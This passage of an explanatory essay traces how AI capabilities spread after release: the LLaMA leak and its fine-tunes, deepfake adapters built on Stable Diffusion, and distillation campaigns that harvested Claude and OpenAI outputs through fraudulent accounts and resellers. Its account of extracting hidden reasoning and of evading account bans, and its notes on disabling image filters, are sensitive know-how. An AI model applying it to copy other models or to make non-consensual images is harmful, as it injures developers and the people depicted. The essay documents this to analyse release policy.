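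Futurism reported that the team spent less than $500 on OpenAI's API and less than $100 on training. Five team members compared Alpaca's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Because they were judging their own project on fairly short tasks, the result is weak evidence that the two models were equally good, but it is decent evidence that LLaMA could now follow instructions.

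Taori and colleagues put a demonstration of Alpaca online but soon took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The model made things up and sometimes produced offensive text. The team also held back the fine-tuned weights while it talked to Meta, but it had published the 52,000 examples and the code, which were enough for others to repeat the work. Before the end of March, the Stanford graduate Eric J. Wang had released Alpaca-LoRA, which achieves a similar result with a small file of extra weights loaded alongside the original model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

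A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with Vicuna at the end of March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The fine-tuning cost around $300. Because the conversations were real and often had several turns, Vicuna became better at conversation than Alpaca.

The group reported that Vicuna reached more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. This figure was widely repeated, but there is some reason to doubt it. The group had asked GPT-4 to score the chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and described the test as non-scientific. A fluent answer in ChatGPT's style could score well without being right, and Vicuna would be good at that style because it was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

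To respect Meta's licence, the group at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to the original weights to get a working model. Only licensed researchers were supposed to have the original weights, but anybody with the torrent could do the same. By 16 April, six weeks after the torrent appeared, Willison (2023) recorded that a version of Vicuna with 7 billion weights was running entirely inside a web browser, where people could use it without an engineer's skills.

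### The Google memo

In early April, the Google engineer Luke Sernau wrote an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that competitors could not easily copy. Someone leaked it on a public chat server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on 4 May. Google confirmed to MIT Technology Review that an employee had written it, but said it was not an official strategy document.

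Sernau's *We Have No Moat*, which SemiAnalysis published, begins its history with the LLaMA leak, which gave outsiders what he considered their first really capable base model. He wrote that there were then "just days between major developments". His timeline includes quantized LLaMA running on ordinary processors, Alpaca, cheap fine-tuning with small added files, and Vicuna. He complained that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He thought Google should put more effort into small models because people can improve them so quickly.

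The memo is a useful record of what happened that spring, but it is much less reliable about the quality of the results. Sernau repeated the 90 percent figure for Vicuna, according to *Google's Internal Memo*, a summary by Continuous Delivery 2.0. His cost comparison also leaves out the most expensive step, training the base model. Meta reported that the 65-billion-parameter model took about a million A100 hours to train. At the $1.50 an hour that the early user was paying, a single training run would cost roughly $1.5 million. Even the 7-billion-parameter model under Alpaca would cost about $120,000. The $100 or $600 that outsiders spent covered the last stage of work on a model that Meta had already paid to train.

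Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable in quality. People kept paying, probably because the free models weren't comparable for most of what they wanted. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, later told The Verge that he rejected its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail.

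### The phishing wave that people expected

"Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote after the leak. CyberScoop considered it "eminently possible" to generate spam or disinformation with LLaMA. The worry was reasonable, because LLaMA had no refusal training that a spammer would first have to remove. The senators described asking ChatGPT and LLaMA for a note in which somebody pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote.

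Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubted that a wave of malicious use would follow. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they pointed out that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years. Apart from one research study, they knew of no documented case of anyone using such a model to harm people, though they knew of many cheating students and low-quality automated articles. Since reporters had easily found those, Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned, someone would probably have noticed large-scale malicious use too.

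Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that cheaper text does little for spammers, who can already write one message and send it to millions of people. The hard part is finding the few who will fall for it. Some scammers even make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only very trusting people reply. This argument is good for bulk email but weaker for personalised conversation, which is limited mainly by the scammer's time. They themselves thought that such conversations were probably the biggest threat from language models. Presser, who expected LLaMA to do far more good than harm, could also imagine a program that telephoned elderly people all day to get their bank details.

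Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months. Three months later, the senators gave two examples of LLaMA misuse, automated chats on the dating app Tinder and the withdrawn Alpaca demonstration. Their example of phishing involved ChatGPT, a closed model.

In July 2023, the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could pay to use for writing fraudulent business emails. It was the first notorious tool of the predicted kind, and it appeared after the leak. But it does not seem to have depended on the leak, because its developer had reportedly used GPT-J, a model from 2021.

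Broader figures don't show a flood either. The FBI's complaint centre received at least 300,000 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2022, and about 193,000 in 2024. Over the same period, Americans' reported losses from all internet crime rose from $10.3 billion to $16.6 billion. A more convincing scam might produce fewer complaints and larger losses, so these figures don't rule out an effect from language models. They also don't show which model wrote a message.

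The obvious wave of scams predicted for soon after March 2023 did not come. Scammers surely use language models, but they could choose among several, and there is little sign that LLaMA gave them anything they could not get elsewhere.

Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worried instead that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each new one in circulation gave people another chance to find a dangerous ability. Figures on spam can't settle whether he was right to worry. As far as anyone can tell, LLaMA had no dangerous ability that mattered much, but his argument would be stronger for a more capable model.

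### Three later escapes

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a quantized copy of an older Mistral model, which the company had made by further training Llama 2. Other people converted the copy back to 16 bits to fine-tune it, although this could not restore the lost precision. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Like Meta with LLaMA, Mistral had already given the files to people outside the company before the public leak, in this case to customers.

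In July 2024, a torrent of Llama 3.1 405B appeared on 4chan about a day before Meta planned to publish the model. The leak had almost no practical consequence. The download was around 800 gigabytes, so many people would barely have finished it before the official release, and few could run the model anyway.

WizardLM-2, which was not leaked, is a more direct test of whether a developer can undo publication. Researchers at Microsoft released it on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other users had copies, which they uploaded again. Microsoft had released the model under a permissive licence, so it had no obvious legal grounds to stop them.

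### Whether the torrent was the decisive moment

The torrent fits the description of a single irreversible event better than any of GPT-2's four releases. After 3 March, refusing an applicant no longer did much to keep the weights from them. The date of the leak was public, and takedowns did not reverse the leak.

But Meta had given up control of individual copies from the first approvals, although this only became obvious on 3 March. It could reliably have prevented a leak only by not sending out the weights at all.

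The effects came later still, and they depended on people who had nothing to do with the leak. On 4 March, someone with the torrent and a normal laptop could do little with the weights. They still needed the corrected settings of 7 March, llama.cpp on 10 March, and the Alpaca recipe on 13 March. The release of each was also irreversible once people had copied it, and none was specific to LLaMA. Hardly anyone has a reason to use the original LLaMA today, while llama.cpp underlies much of the software people use to run newer models on their own computers. Presser had predicted something like this for the weights, noting that by 2023 nobody cared any more about the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which people had also once called dangerous.

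A defender of the single-event view can reply that none of these later steps would have happened without the torrent. Few people would have wanted a program for running LLaMA if only licensed researchers had the model, and the weight differences published for Vicuna were useless without LLaMA's original weights. The torrent contained the part that volunteers could not have made themselves, and the later additions were cheap by comparison. GPT-J had been public since 2021 without setting off anything similar, so an open model alone was evidently not enough.

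This is right about much of what happened in March and April 2023, but not about every step. Stanford made Alpaca with a licensed copy of LLaMA and would presumably have published the same examples and code without the leak. Databricks then fine-tuned GPT-J on those examples and found that even this older model could learn to follow instructions reasonably well. It called the result Dolly. Schneier on Security's *Open-Source LLMs* (2023) lists Dolly among five new open models and describes most of them as built on LLaMA, but only Alpaca and HuggingChat were. Databricks started from EleutherAI's models, and the developers of Cerebras-GPT and StableLM trained their own.

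Other capable models were also on the way. MosaicML released a 7-billion-parameter model in May with a licence that allowed commercial use, and an institute in Abu Dhabi published the 40-billion-parameter Falcon soon afterwards. Llama 2 came four and a half months after the torrent. Without the leak, the same burst of tool-building would probably have started around one of these models, so the leak brought it forward by roughly two to five months. The leak may have had a slightly larger effect than that, because Meta cited demand for the first LLaMA, and what people had built with it, in explaining why it was opening Llama 2, and some of that demand came from people who had seen what others were doing with the leaked copy.

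## Stable Diffusion: adapters and the spread of deepfakes

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes images from written descriptions. Stability AI published its weights on 22 August 2022, half a year before Meta announced LLaMA. The harm people predicted from Stable Diffusion happened, while the scams they predicted from LLaMA mostly did not. People used Stable Diffusion, and later models like it, to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, including sexual images of women who had never agreed to them. Other people built most of the tools for this in the few years after the release, and companies and governments have since tried to remove some of them.

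### The leak, the release and the licence

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but much faster. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers got the weights first, with a public release to follow soon. Two partners, the New York company Runway and a research group at LMU Munich, had led the development.

The weights leaked on 4chan before the public release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to 17 August. The leak mattered much less than LLaMA's because Stability AI published the weights itself five days later.

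Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the model ran on most recent consumer hardware, so nobody had to shrink it first, the way Gerganov and others later shrank LLaMA. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, pointed out that the licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, allowed commercial use. It also banned some uses, including harassment, and required anyone who shared a modified version to pass on the same rules. The licence gives a developer grounds to sue someone who breaks the rules, but doesn't help the developer identify them.

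The package also included a filter that blocked unwanted images by default. Users could disable it, according to the French AI magazine ActuIA.

### How an adapter works

The original Stable Diffusion could make sexual images but was less good at depicting a particular person, which fine-tuning can fix. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and produces a new file as large as the original. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that people load together with the unchanged original model.

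The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), more than a year before Stable Diffusion came out, to fine-tune language models such as GPT-3 with fewer computing resources.

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Fine-tuning replaces a matrix W with W + ΔW, where ΔW holds the changes and is normally as big as W itself. LoRA keeps W fixed and builds ΔW by multiplying two thin matrices, B and A:

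W + ΔW = W + BA

B has as many rows as W, and A has as many columns as W. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is small and equals the number of rows in A.

If W is a matrix with three rows and three columns and the adapter has a rank of 1, then B is a column of three numbers, such as 1, 2 and 0, and A is a row of three, such as 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Adding their product to W increases the first row by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, increases the second row by twice as much and leaves the third unchanged. Six numbers therefore set all nine changes, but each row of changes has to be a multiple of the same row, so the adapter can't make every possible change.

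The saving is much larger in a real model. If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, an adapter of rank r needs r × (n_in + n_out) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8:

- W contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values.
- B and A together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values, or about 0.4 percent as many.

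At 16 bits each, the new values take up 131 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the original matrix. A whole adapter is larger because it changes many matrices, but it is still small enough to share easily.

So little is enough because the base model can already generate bodies, rooms and light, and the adapter only has to add a face or a style. The adapter is useless by itself but works with any copy of the base model. Once one person has trained it, anyone who downloads it can use it without knowing how to train anything.

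This made adapters worth paying for. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, let users offer rewards for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of these requests were for LoRAs, and noted that buyers were getting reusable tools as well as images.

### Counting the deepfake variants

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure how many such tools were publicly available. They first collected every model on Civitai that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80 percent were LoRAs.

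For a closer look, they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open-weight image model from Black Forest Labs. They excluded rarely used models and plain copies, and on Civitai they included only LoRAs. They then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and judged whether each was meant to depict a real person.

| Models examined | Number | Aimed at a real person | Share |
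|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

About 96 percent of these deepfake models depicted women. On Civitai, people downloaded models of women roughly 60 times as often as those of men. Many of the subjects were actors or musicians, but some were hardly famous. One person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

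The growth was gradual. The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, when Civitai launched. Users added an average of about 1,300 a month over the 26 months to December 2024, and almost 2,400 in that final month. Monthly additions jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. Part of the growth therefore followed a second release of weights, by a different company, two years after Stable Diffusion's.

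Download counts don't show how many people used these models or how many images they made, since one person may download 50 adapters and use none, while another makes thousands of images with one. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the models produced. Some of the models may not have been meant for sexual images. Only 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The count of models also depends on makers tagging their own work, and it misses models that people trained at home or shared privately.

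### Withdrawing version 1.5

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Hugging Face's discussion page *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. Two of the companies behind the model had briefly disagreed about whether this was a release or a leak.

The more serious attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion came in 2024. Researchers at Stanford University had found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train several image generators. They identified an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted distributors to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. In late August, Runway removed that version, 1.5,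 from Hugging Face. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

By 7 September, a community copy was on the same site, Hugging Face. Its page has since shown 2.36 million downloads, and Hawkins and colleagues put downloads of version 1.5 at more than 3 million a month in early 2025. Many of those were probably servers fetching the file automatically, so they don't represent 3 million people. Still, there is no sign that the removal made the model hard to get. One user uploaded another copy to Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, explaining that Runway had taken its own page down and describing the model as several generations out of date.

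People still wanted version 1.5 partly because they had built so much on it. Every adapter made for it, including the many harmless ones, needs it to work.

### Civitai changes its rules

Until 2025, Civitai's rules banned mature or suggestive images of real people on the site but did not clearly ban the models that could make them. An uploader could post a model of an actress with inoffensive sample images, and people who downloaded it could then use it to make the kind of images the site banned.

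Payment companies did more to change this than the researchers or the people depicted. The news site 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that in April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made it harder to find. Civitai's card processor still cut it off from 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* covered the announcement).

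On 22 May, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) described this as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Many users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media observed in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them.

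### What people put back

Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to identify more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face. Volunteers had downloaded them before Civitai deleted them and reuploaded them there under meaningless names, so that searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed which file was which.

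One in ten is a minimum, because the volunteers were still uploading. Even so, those models had become harder to find. A casual visitor could come across them while browsing Civitai, but afterwards had to know that the index existed.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied a wider group of 23,947 models on eight sites. The models' makers advertised them for purposes that the main sites forbid or restrict. Most offered sexual content, and over a third copied characters or other intellectual property. Only 935 were for depicting real people. Civitai had removed 997 of the models, but copies of all 997 were still available through an archive with no published content rules.

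Many of the archive's copies date from 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai first tightened its rules. So many arriving on one day looks more like somebody copying in bulk than thousands of people deciding to move, though Wang and colleagues call it a migration. Either way, the copies were in place a month before Civitai banned depictions of real people.

Wang and colleagues also found that new harmful uploads to Civitai hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is poor evidence that the ban on depicting real people was ineffective, because the ban began only on 22 May and covered a small part of the uploads they counted.

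*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from an analysis of 282,154 posts in a 4chan community that makes sexual deepfakes. Mentions of models, adapters and similar resources rose in July and August 2025, shortly after the ban, and then fell. Medeiros and colleagues think people may have started sharing there instead of on Civitai. One user complained that since the ban they'd had to make private adapters and could not find the ones they wanted. Guides shared in the community linked to 156 adapters depicting 141 women, far fewer than the 50,000 models Civitai had deleted.

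### Whether use fell

Civitai's ban probably reduced the casual use of celebrity adapters. Nobody has shown that the number of deepfakes fell, and there is some reason to doubt that it did.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from another 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes, almost 600 a day. There is no earlier count of the board to compare this with. A commercial detector attributed 42 percent of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion or SDXL, a later and larger model in the same family. It attributed two thirds of the videos to Wan, another open-weight model. Of the sexual models that users linked to through one archive, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

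Cui and colleagues also found that 56 percent of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier research. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because some of the earlier research studied a website that allowed only celebrities. It still matters for judging the ban, because making an adapter takes at least about 20 photographs of a person, which are easy to find for an actress but harder to find for a classmate. Newer tools can work from a single photograph without an adapter for that person, so deleting adapters of named people does little to protect anyone targeted with those tools.

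Such tools were easy to find in 2026. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a European watchdog had tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman when plainly asked.

The new laws mostly deal with the images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has required websites to remove such images after a victim's request. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) gives the deadline as 48 hours and counts 48 states with laws of their own. Medeiros and colleagues point out that the federal law doesn't cover people who share adapters or teach others to make them. Some state laws ban creating such images, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian,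 2026) notes that several don't make clear who counts as the creator.

Enforcement against distributors can still remove many deepfakes at once. In September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites with deepfake videos of some 1,200 people, Bradbury (2026) reported in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*. These laws may therefore reduce how many people see a deepfake even if they don't stop anyone from making it.

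### Whether the release made all this foreseeable

One could object that August 2022 was the decisive moment and that everything since has been a predictable result. Users on 4chan had made pornographic deepfakes with the leaked weights before Stability AI published them. Ding and colleagues recount that Reddit users had been putting celebrities' faces into pornography since 2017, and that an app from 2019 that undressed women in photographs had more than 95,000 active users. LoRA was already public. Stability AI could have foreseen that some people would switch off the filter and train the model on women they knew or admired. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly treats misuse of video models as a predictable result of companies' choices.

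This is a good argument about responsibility. Stability AI had a clear warning five days before the release and went ahead. A developer that can foresee a harm should consider it before publishing. But decisions made after a release can still affect how large a foreseeable harm becomes. Civitai hosted models of real people for two and a half years, let users offer rewards for them, and then removed at least 50,000 once its payments were at stake. If it had banned them in 2022, some of the 15 million downloads would have happened elsewhere, but surely not all. Black Forest Labs also released Flux when the misuse of Stable Diffusion was well known.

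Similar harm is possible even when a model's weights are private. Around the end of 2025, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to a report that Cui and colleagues cite. Because Grok's image model is closed, xAI could at least change what the model would produce for all users at once.

Once enough people have downloaded an adapter, it is as hard to recall as a base model, so Cui and colleagues argue that hosting sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication instead of deleting them afterwards. A site like Civitai faced a new decision about whether to publish each time someone uploaded a model.

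## Distillation through paid access: copying abilities without copying weights

Keeping a model's weights private, as xAI did with Grok's, doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model on the first model's answers. Stanford trained Alpaca this way on a small scale in 2023. By September 2026, Anthropic was accusing China's Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July.

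Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses the term "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) for covertly training a model on the outputs of another company's model, usually against that company's terms of use.

### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A distiller sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student to make the rest more likely. The student gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss:

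loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The sum runs over all positions. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.73.

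The teacher calculates probabilities too, but an outsider usually sees only the token that came out. A developer distilling its own model can use the whole set:

loss = −Σ Σ p(v) log q(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the teacher gives v at that position. Suppose that after "The film was" the teacher gives "good" 60 percent, "great" 30 percent and "long" 10 percent. The developer gets all three numbers from a single query, while an outsider gets one word and needs many samples to learn that "great" is half as likely as "good". Over enough samples, both methods train the student toward the same probabilities, so hiding them makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

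Hiding the reasoning is a bigger obstacle. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working on a hard mathematics problem before it answers "204". A student model trained on the working can learn from every step, but one trained only on "204" gets little information about how to reach it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracting this hidden reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore withhold the raw reasoning or show only a summary.

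A bare answer is still of some use, because the distiller can let the student attempt the problem many times and train it on the attempts that reach 204. But this takes much more computation, and it fails if the student never gets the right answer.

### Using the teacher as a grader or a source of tasks

Some of what companies call distillation uses the teacher model to score the student's answers rather than to provide answers for it to copy. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the teacher gives four attempts 2, 3, 3 and 8 points, training favours the fourth. The student could in principle become better than the teacher, since recognising good work is often easier than producing it.

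The teacher can also write the tasks. A programming exercise with automatic tests is useful for training even if the teacher never solves it, because the tests grade the student's answers.

These uses are hard to distinguish from normal business use. Many companies pay to have a strong model grade a weaker one's work, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it lists also has benign uses. These uses also make counts of exchanges hard to compare, because one exchange may contain an hour of programming work and another a single score.

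### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

OpenAI raised the issue with Congress first, in a memo dated 12 February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had written code to access American models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes OpenAI's distinction between legitimate distillation and the creation of "imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities", which OpenAI does not allow. Google also reported that commercially motivated groups were trying to clone Gemini, but did not name them.

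In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly targeted Claude's skill at programming and at working through long tasks with software tools. DeepSeek targeted its reasoning and also used Claude as a grader.

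Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The labs went through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning a single account achieved little.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it checked the timing against the company's public product plans. This is the right sort of evidence, but most of it consists of Anthropic's own customer records, so outsiders cannot check much of it.

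Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that improves its model also improves the outputs that paying users can train on, and MiniMax was evidently prepared to take advantage of this quickly.

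### What 13 million answers cost

Assume that each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output and that output cost $15 per million tokens. Then:

- 13 million × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens
- 26,000 million × $15 per million = $390,000

This estimate leaves out the cost of the prompts, the staff and the answers that MiniMax threw away. Long programming sessions could easily produce ten times as many tokens, which would raise the bill to $3.9 million. But resellers that use stolen payment cards can charge less than the official price. Under the original assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $4,500.

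Training on the answers is cheap too. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training on 26 billion tokens would therefore take about 5 × 10²¹ operations for a student that uses 32 billion weights on each token. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need roughly 3,500 hours, which would cost $7,000 at $2 an hour.

The base model is the expensive part. DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. American security agencies have called this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That criticism is fair if the true cost includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models. What DeepSeek itself paid for their answers, however, may have been too little to change the total much.

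### Wider accusations, and the replies

More accusations followed. In April, the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns". When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it matched leading Western models, critics immediately accused the company of distilling them, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was by far the largest, more than ten times the size of MiniMax's February campaign.

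| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
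| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than five times its whole February total. Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic had been building tools to find such traffic.

Some companies had also begun using their customers' requests as prompts. Anthropic reported that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar. Real requests make good training data, as Vicuna's developers had found with ChatGPT conversations. They also contain private information, and Anthropic found passwords and surveillance records among them.

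SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that provided those users with access and recorded what they exchanged with the model. A company can therefore distil a model without having an account with the model's developer.

The US government went further than Anthropic. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies accused six companies of distillation and called it the "core" of their development strategy. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Their list for Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model.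 The agencies may have had good intelligence and edited it badly, but these lists are poor support for their claim that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It said it had first observed the campaign in early July, and it linked part of the activity to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

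The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry mostly defended distillation in general. It did not address the fake accounts or the rerouted customers, which are harder to defend.

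Many people outside China also saw a double standard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a sceptical reaction to the February disclosure and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The comparison is a fair comment on how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

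Reuters gathered evidence from sources other than the accusers for a report that AsiaOne carried on 17 November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show distillation moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

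The Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread and that much of it was never secret. It can't confirm Anthropic's counts, because researchers don't publish papers about fraudulent accounts.

### How much of the ability transfers

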